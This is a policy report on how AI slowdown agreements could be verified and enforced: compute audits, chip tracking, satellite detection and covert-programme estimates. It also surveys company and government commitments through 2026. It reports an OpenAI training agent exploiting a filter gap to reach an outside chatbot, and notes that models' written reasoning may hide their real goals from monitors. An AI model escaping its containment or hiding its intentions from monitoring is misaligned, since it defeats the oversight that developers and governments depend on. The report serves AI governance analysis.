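Dean and Larsen designed the most detailed scheme for auditing AI companies, to limit the share of compute spent on making AI more capable. An auditor starts from the company's log of jobs. If an AI agent started a research job, the entry links to that agent and to any further jobs that job started, so the auditor can trace the work back to a person. For customer use, the entry shows whether the company will train on the text and includes the conversation unless the company has promised not to keep it.

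The chip-hours a company logs should match the hours its chips could have run. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If its logs cover 28 million, it has to account for the other 17%. Some chips will have been idle because they were spares, had broken down or had not yet started work. But in Dean and Larsen's example only 7% of compute is idle, so an auditor should ask about the remaining 10% or so.

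Nobody could check how the company has classified every job, so the auditor examines a random sample of those it says are unrelated to capabilities, giving larger jobs a greater chance of selection. If a share *f* of that compute is really capabilities research, the probability that a sample of *n* jobs includes at least one mislabelled job is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

An auditor who examines 30 jobs has an 84% chance of catching the deception if the company has mislabelled 6% of the compute, but only a 26% chance if it has mislabelled 1%. To have a 95% chance of catching the smaller deception, the auditor would need to examine about 300 jobs. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every mislabelled job they examine. If they recognise only half, the 84% falls to 60%.

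The company publishes its totals with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest putting these reports in the safety framework that California already requires, then moving them to financial disclosures or another channel where false reporting carries real liability. Executives might still lie, or employees might conspire without their knowledge, but the threat of liability would give a chief executive good reason to investigate before signing.

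Dean and Larsen argue that with additional security measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company was trying hard to deceive them. This estimate is for a proposed design and could prove optimistic. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut from 66%, but not to enforce a ban on large training runs, because a company with a million chips could hide the work of 60,000 of them within the error. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, those 60,000 could complete 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks.

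### When the government may be cheating too

Company logs are weak evidence if the host government wants to deceive a rival, so foreign inspectors would need their own measurements. They could count the chips, control access to the building and attach devices to the cables that record what enters and leaves each rack (a cabinet of chips). The company would state what each rack was doing, such as answering customers' questions with an approved model. Inspectors would choose some of the answers at random and recompute them on a separate server. If the results did not match, the rack had been doing something else.

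Inspectors would need to recompute only a small share of a company's answers. If they check one answer in 1,000, a company that falsifies 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that falsifies 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. The method works only if each answer requires limited computation, because otherwise the company could hide a large job behind a few answers.

Inspectors could also limit how fast the racks communicate. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to it, whereas a rack that serves customers mostly sends and receives text. If a model had a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, of one byte each, sending a full update at ten megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, while chips in ordinary training exchange updates every few seconds. Training methods designed for slow connections could greatly reduce the delay, though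 it is unclear how well they would work for the largest models.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres, in principle using parts already on sale. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. If this works, it would help with the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, since inspectors would learn whether a country was complying without learning much else. But guards and inspectors would still have to check that nobody had rewired the devices.

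The equipment for verifying what data centres are doing isn't ready yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, says that within a few years such verification could be possible if governments make a serious effort. They could start with cruder checks, such as shutting down some chips and sealing the racks, but these would also interrupt permitted work.

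### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the limits METR faced without such access when it investigated the risk of losing control of AI at four companies. METR had to write its questions in advance and show that each was clearly relevant. It could ask whether the companies had built any models to reason in "neuralese" instead of words, and all four said no. But it could not ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed.

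An evaluator working on site could ask follow-up questions and hear about projects that a questionnaire had left out. This would help an auditor identify mislabelled jobs, because an experiment's purpose may be unclear from its code but obvious to the people running it. Cotra is enthusiastic about this kind of assessment, though she thinks anything less than full openness would make it harder to know whether AI systems are trustworthy.

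Bank supervision offers a precedent. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest national banks throughout the year. They can inspect internal records and question staff, and the law restricts what they may reveal, so a bank can be open with them without informing its competitors. Unlike most AI evaluators, they do not need permission from the company they inspect.

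Even so, bank examiners can miss serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, although dozens of examiners were assigned to the bank. Examiners may also become too friendly with the people they supervise. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded meetings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. AI companies could win over their evaluators in the same way, and could also offer them much better-paid jobs. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company worked.

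Embedded evaluators would be most useful against a company that was hiding something from its own government. They could do little about a secret government programme, because the government would not give them access to it.

### Following the chips

Inspectors would probably find a hidden programme more easily by tracking chips than by searching for buildings. Developers can increasingly train a model across several small data centres, so none has to be large enough to attract attention. But as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out, only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Inspectors at those factories could count new chips and follow each one to a registered data centre.

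Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make. He thinks chips could be easier to control, because manufacturers can build security features into them. Manufacturers could design a chip to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue.

A trusted server could also verify roughly where the chip was. It would send the chip a random message, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method depends on keeping the key secret, since another machine with a copy could reply in the chip's place.

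Chips already sold are harder to track, because sales records may identify the first buyer without showing who ended up with the chips. FDD (2026), an American think tank, reports that it is unclear how many restricted chips have gone to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Orders from Southeast Asia, where many of those subsidiaries are, have risen sharply, but so has ordinary data centre construction there. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and company data and found that restricted Nvidia chips were probably still reaching China through routes that included universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

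Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). The full report, CNAS (2025), notes that six news outlets had independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling. Chinese developers also had a strong motive, since of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

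Researchers studying American export controls could not estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten. This is worrying, but China never agreed to those controls. Under a treaty, inspectors from both countries could follow each chip from the factory, though they would still have to find the ones sold earlier.

### Power, heat and satellite images

A large data centre needs a strong power supply. It also needs a lot of cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that researchers can see this equipment in satellite images. They combine the images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's computing power in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of an Nvidia H100 chip.

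According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, the most powerful known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and it draws 946 megawatts. At the same efficiency, hidden sites of different sizes would need roughly this much power:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.7 megawatts | 4 years |
| 20,000 | 17 megawatts | 5 months |
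| 140,000 | 120 megawatts | 3 weeks |
| 1.5 million | 1,280 megawatts | 2 days |

The times assume all the chips work together at 40% of their peak speed. The largest site would use more electricity than a typical nuclear reactor produces, so it would be very hard to hide. But many factories use 17 megawatts, so a satellite analyst would have no obvious reason to suspect a site that used that much.

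Epoch AI mostly tracks sites their owners are not trying to hide. Its database now includes Chinese sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre in Horinger. But *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* says that sites below 100 megawatts can add up to a lot of computing power, and that researchers may find a site without learning who uses it.

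Satellite images are a good way to check a country's declarations. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found activity that did not match the companies' announcements. But a government trying to hide chips could use existing industrial buildings or build underground, and would not publish a permit. Inspectors could still look for unexplained electricity use and purchases of cooling equipment, but this evidence would be less conclusive than a photograph of a new data centre.

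### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies could also watch for well-known AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Georgy Flerov noticed a similar silence among American physicists in 1942. Someone in the programme might also talk. Suppose 200 people know about it, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within three years is 45%. If each person's chance is 1% per year, the chance rises to 99.8%.

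Nobody knows which figure is more accurate. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret far more effectively than either figure would imply, but a government might find it harder to isolate AI researchers who have friends and job offers abroad. A treaty could make disclosure more likely by offering whistleblowers asylum and rewards, and by letting inspectors interview researchers in private. Governments would also have to protect honest employees from the suspicion that such offers create.

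These methods partly overlap, so their chances of success do not add up. A programme small enough to escape satellites is also likely to employ fewer people and buy less equipment. Still, a government planning to cheat would have to evade all of them without knowing everything its rival could see.

### How much could a country hide?

According to a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Dean and Larsen, considered what would happen if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement. The group estimated that, if both governments acted competently, China could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

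The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the group expects the world's total to reach about 200 million by 2029. The hidden stock would be less than 1% of that total but more than any known AI data centre holds today. It would be spread over many sites, so the chips would probably work together less efficiently than assumed in the table above.

One of the group's members noted that the estimate leaves out the chance of discovering the project after it starts. That could make a large difference, since the programme would have to run for years without an informant or a mistake. But the estimate also assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan well. The members disagreed about covert projects during the work, and say more research could substantially improve the analysis.

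### Two designs for an agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that fears superintelligence would kill everyone, has drafted a treaty that aims to halt AI progress until people can continue safely. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, which aims to let AI advance slowly under joint American and Chinese control. In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

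| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring from 10²² | A ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together |
| Inspection | Monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and inspections of suspicious sites | Nearly all chips in licensed data centres that the other country can inspect |
| AI research | A ban on work that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train | Publication of nearly all research, and bans on methods that the countries consider too dangerous |
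| Penalty | Escalating measures, with sabotage or force as a last resort | Destruction of the violator's data centres |

MIRI's limits are simpler to check. Sixteen H100 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone trying to break the limit quickly would need a cluster large enough to require monitoring. Any training run above the limit would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge how capable a model was. Under Plan A, inspectors would need to know much more, because data centres would keep training new models and serving customers.

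Plan A would make up for this by opening the research to outsiders. As Cotra explains, they could see the training code, designs and results, and run their own experiments. The models and customers' data would remain protected. If a company broke a rule, researchers at rival companies could notice and object immediately, even if the rule was too vague to define every case. This would greatly help auditors, but AI companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China.

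The penalties are the weakest part of Plan A. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, and its chips would stop working unless the other kept sending permission. In the scenario, American data centres are in Mongolia and Chinese ones are in Canada. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives a reason to doubt that a government would carry out the threat. If China discovered American cheating and destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, so China might prefer to keep its data centres and join the race.

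The penalty would also have to follow quickly. Plan A lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. Forethought calculates that by then, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks. Inspectors who needed several days to investigate might be too late. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems impose the penalty without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it seems very dangerous, because a single false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

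MIRI's agreement would face the same doubts about whether governments would use force. But it would give them more time to respond, because nobody could legally accumulate enough chips to race at short notice.

### What if fewer chips are enough?

The strongest objection to both designs is that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a hidden programme would need. After Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute, backslashN worried that unmonitored chips could become dangerous very soon, or might be dangerous already. Plan A would publish new algorithms on the assumption that nobody could make full use of them outside monitored data centres.

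Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that better methods had since cut the requirement to a third. On those guesses, matching it would now take about 10²⁶ operations, which a hidden stock of 140,000 H100-equivalents could perform in three weeks. His reply is therefore reassuring only if the serious danger comes from models well beyond Fable 5.0, or if developing them takes many experiments as well as the final training run.

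A simple calculation shows how long an agreement might last. Suppose that a hidden programme has a share *s* of the compute that the leading developers were using for all their work when the halt began. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year and the programme can use every improvement, it catches up with the halted developers after

ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*) years

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Hidden programme with 1% of the compute | Hidden programme with 0.1% of the compute |
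|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 17 years |
| 1.2 times | 25 years | 38 years |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips would give the agreement about two more years. Reducing the yearly gain to 1.5 times would give it about seven. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters more than finding the last few chips. The calculation leaves out the skill of the researchers, the possibility that hidden chips will fail and not be replaced, and how dangerous it would be to catch up.

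### Restricting research

MIRI proposes restricting the research that makes training more efficient. A hidden programme would then have to make its own discoveries, with far fewer people and chips than the AI industry has now. The table suggests that this could extend an agreement by many years, even if some researchers broke the rules.

Restricting research on AI training methods would intrude on science more than any other measure in either plan. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train might also let a hospital run a useful one on an ordinary computer. Inspectors could not detect a new idea by counting chips, so they would have to question researchers, examine their work and prevent them from publishing some of it. A government could abuse those powers to silence critics or protect favoured companies.

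Publishing everything, as Plan A proposes, would help open science but also hidden programmes. The AI Futures Project hopes to reduce this problem by steering companies towards improvements that are hard to copy or work only with enormous amounts of compute. That might work for large collections of training tasks or software designed around particular chips, but it would not work for a simple new algorithm that anyone could read about and use.

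### Lowering the thresholds

Governments could also lower the thresholds as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to prevent people from training the same model. The limit of 16 chips would also have to fall, to less than one chip.

Inspectors might then have to monitor even people with a powerful computer at home. Automatic checks on new chips could limit the intrusion by reporting only whether a chip had taken part in a large training run. But older chips can't run these checks, and many people would reasonably fear that a government could use the same system to learn what else they were doing. Lower thresholds would also produce more false alarms, leaving inspectors less time to investigate serious alarms.

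### Keeping the monitored projects ahead

Plan A would instead keep the monitored projects ahead of any hidden one. They would have nearly all the world's chips and would keep adding more. One of the plan's authors points out that algorithms can spread to a secret project but computing power cannot, so the plan adds chips while strictly limiting the algorithms that companies may use. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

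Letting monitored projects continue to advance would weaken the incentive to cheat, because a secret programme would have to catch up with systems that kept improving. The monitored systems might also help to find the secret programme or defend against it. But AI would continue to become more capable, so this approach would not suit anyone who wants a complete halt. It also relies on safety research keeping up with the monitored projects. If the research fell behind, their systems would be the most dangerous in the world.

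Forethought would initially do the opposite, halting the growth in computing power and letting algorithms improve slowly. This would leave less computing power available for a sudden race if the agreement collapsed. But stolen algorithms are more useful to a hidden programme than news of a rival's larger data centre, so the monitored projects would have to protect their research much better and could not publish all of it. Forethought says it does not know which approach is safer, but it prefers to limit chips first because governments could build more later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centres.

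None of these measures would work indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten predicts that if a university's computers become powerful enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals will be unable to verify an agreement, because anyone could hide a few machines. Preventing that altogether might require authoritarian controls or slower economic growth. Plan A therefore treats the agreement as a chance to solve the safety problems within a decade or two, while the necessary computers are still large enough to find.

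## How far have AI developers and governments bound themselves to slow down?

Companies have slowed some of their own AI development, but no law yet limits how fast they may go. These are the main steps so far, roughly from the least binding to the most:

| Step | Who could enforce it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023, asking for a six-month pause | Nobody | No leading developer paused |
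| Statement of 2025, asking for a ban on superintelligence | Nobody | No leading AI country adopted it |
| Employees' request of July 2026 | Nobody | Company leaders began to propose plans |
| OpenAI's pauses of 2026 | OpenAI | Some training stopped for two weeks, then more of it for 11 days |
| Anthropic's commitments | Anthropic | Outside evaluators started work inside the company |
| White House accord | Nobody directly | Six companies set dates for hiring auditors |
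| US-China hotline | The two governments | They agreed on a way to report incidents |
| State and European laws | State attorneys general and the European Commission | Companies must publish safety policies and report incidents |

### Open letters and statements

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had registered an AI company, xAI, that same month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. For a while, OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked, but only because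 it already planned to.

Governments and companies responded to the letter mostly by discussing how to test AI. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not mention slowing down. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before releasing them, and in November 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. None of these promises would have delayed a model that passed its developer's own tests.

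The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence went much further. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for less, but some of them had the power to slow their own companies. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signers said that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Such knowledge could matter a good deal in an assurance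 game, where each side will stop only if it expects the others to. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In response to the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible hacking abilities, OpenAI went beyond the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that it announced in August 2026. Immediately after the attack, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a safer form, then checked the other jobs one by one. While its largest planned training run was on hold, it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

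According to OpenAI, the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers isolated risky jobs more strictly, so that a single break-in should no longer give an agent access to the internet. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which capable models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the extra computing the monitoring requires. Part of the monitoring relies on models' written reasoning, which does not always reveal their real goals. Pachocki told Fortune that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

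On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced these changes, an agent got past its restrictions again. While practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet, it found a gap in the filter that controls which site names a program can look up. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to pause all training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. It would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and running more simulated attacks on the system.

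The September halt covered much more work than the August pause and had a public exit condition, but it was short. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the escape. OpenAI set the exit condition itself and decided when it had met it.

During the halt, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). But on 29 September, with the halt still in force, the company launched a personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more independent. OpenAI had stopped the work it considered most dangerous but kept selling and improving its other products.

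The halt led to lasting changes. In October OpenAI said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). According to OpenAI, by November its strongest models were continually testing the barriers meant to contain them, and a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures make a future halt easier to carry out, but they don't oblige OpenAI to order one.

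### Anthropic's commitments

In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Less than a month later, Amodei published a three-step plan to slow AI development across the industry. Companies would first give embedded evaluators lasting access to their offices, training methods and models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

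Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and outside evaluators have since begun working at the company. Huamani and Chan report that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's plan.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, let auditors test them, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also stop AI from improving itself too fast and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic took first steps towards following the principles voluntarily, including the 14-day waiting period and the six-week delay to one pretraining run. Lifland estimates that those two measures would delay dangerous capabilities by a few weeks at most.

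Anthropic can abandon these commitments at any time. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the public good as well as profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. Shareholders are unlikely to demand a slowdown that would cost them money.

Karpf argues against letting companies set the pace. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, while those paid a similar salary would depend on the same funders as the company. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy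 company collapsed in 2001. He also accuses Amodei of supporting only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage.

Karpf is right that evaluators without legal powers are a weak check on a company. But he wrote in September, and part of his criticism now seems out of date. In his November essay, Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves and asked Congress to require the measures Anthropic had adopted. Anthropic might still benefit from such a law, since its rivals would have to change more than it would.

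### What competition law allows

Companies that agree to slow down together could break the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule against deals between competitors to limit output without considering why they made them. Managers who make such deals can go to prison, and customers who lost money can sue for three times their losses.

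AI companies that agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement against an antitrust challenge by claiming that it protects the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not let competitors defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to wait 90 days before using each new model for research would rely on a similar argument.

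Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman says OpenAI does not have to wait for an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Both are probably right, because they are talking about different kinds of action. Each company can slow down on its own, and companies can usually develop safety tests together, since courts weigh the benefits of shared standards against any harm to competition. A joint limit on the rate of progress is legally much riskier. Pachocki's common limits on pretraining loss could carry the same risk if companies adopted them by private agreement.

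The US government could remove most of the antitrust risk companies would face if they agreed to slow down together. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, although its answer would not stop customers or state governments from suing. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors that serve national defence, and the companies taking part gain a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The Trump administration used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also require every company to slow down, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

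### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

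The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically sums up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

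The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held its first board review. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

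The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. If a company publicly promised to hire an auditor and then did not, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the broken promise as deceptive. But a company could meet every deadline without slowing down, because the accord does not require it to stop training when an auditor finds a serious problem. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, and neither has any Chinese developer.

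The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models under an executive order of 2 June, but had not published it by September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether the government could use a review to delay a dangerous model.

### State laws and proposals for a federal one

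OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out its compliance policy for two binding laws, California's frontier AI act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. Neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI, but each can give a company's promises some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised in that policy to halt at a certain level of danger could therefore break the law by continuing. The penalty is tiny for a company raising tens of billions of dollars, and the company can rewrite the policy if it publishes its reasons. The European Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue, and can restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk.

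In September OpenAI endorsed four more bills that California's legislature had passed. One would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, another would regulate AI auditors, and the other two deal with children's use of chatbots and the sale of synthetic genes. OpenAI also supports New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, hopes states will converge on common rules that Congress can later adopt nationally.

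He also wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements for the few companies at the frontier. OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these state bills, and he attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Some caution is warranted because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group in 2025 that opposes strict state laws on AI. But publicly asking for binding rules at least makes it harder for the company to oppose a reasonable bill later.

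In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. AI companies in the United States could therefore end up with neither strong state laws nor a federal law to restrain them.

### Agreements between countries

The White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China during a Chinese state visit in September 2026. Either government could use it to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but that line did not limit their weapons. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

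China's published position supports safety rules but asserts a right to keep developing AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control and that every country has an equal right to develop it. It also opposes the use of exclusive blocs to hold back other countries' AI. The Chinese government's action plan of July 2025 calls for more testing and risk assessment, but also for faster construction of data centres and wider use of AI. Neither document proposes slowing development. China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, headquartered in Shanghai.

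This makes the third step of Amodei's plan difficult. He wants the United States to seek China's cooperation while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He would keep the restrictions because they help preserve the lead that would allow American companies to slow down without falling behind. But they also make a slowdown less attractive to China, whose officials can reasonably see them as an attempt to hold the country back. A speed limit agreed while the restrictions were in force could look like a way to preserve the American lead.

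Amodei thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. He considers a requirement to test models before release harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison holds if a small lead in AI matters little. But if a lead of a few months could be decisive, even a modest slowdown would require the leader to give up a great deal.

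Britain hopes to agree international principles for AI through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain to pursue when it chairs the group in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and said that people must always keep control. But G20 agreements are not legally binding, and he has indicated that international principles should come before a British law.

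The other members may not want what Burnham is offering. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina in September, opens by promising higher productivity and faster economic growth. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that the American delegation rejected global governance of AI altogether at a summit in India in February. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) finds that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, moved further apart during the summer. The hotline shows that they can still agree on a small measure that serves both.

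### Slow down, stop or carry on

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping AI development: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose enormous benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. On this view, the risk depends on how carefully developers work, so companies should slow down enough to work carefully.

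People who want a full halt doubt that anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. If they are right, slowing down only postpones the disaster unless researchers solve the problem in time. It also lets companies that profit from continuing decide whether to continue. A halt with an exit condition would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that the next step was safe before taking it. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases applies a version of this reasoning to individual training runs. Supporters of a halt have a harder time explaining how to bring one about, because the two countries whose agreement matters most have not even agreed to slow down.

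The Trump administration worries that any slowdown would help China. None of the American companies' promises apply to Chinese developers, and the United States cannot yet verify what those developers are doing. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead and its influence over how the world uses AI. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone for long, but a weaker objection to developing the means of verification, which the employees asked for in July.

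Fear of China can also be a reason to pause. The administration reportedly asked AI companies to pause cryptography research partly because China might steal the results. The same reasoning could apply to any dangerous model that a company cannot protect, since building it first is of little use if a rival can copy it.

### Commercial pressure and public opinion

Commercial competition has continued throughout. When the accord was signed, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of more than $2 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

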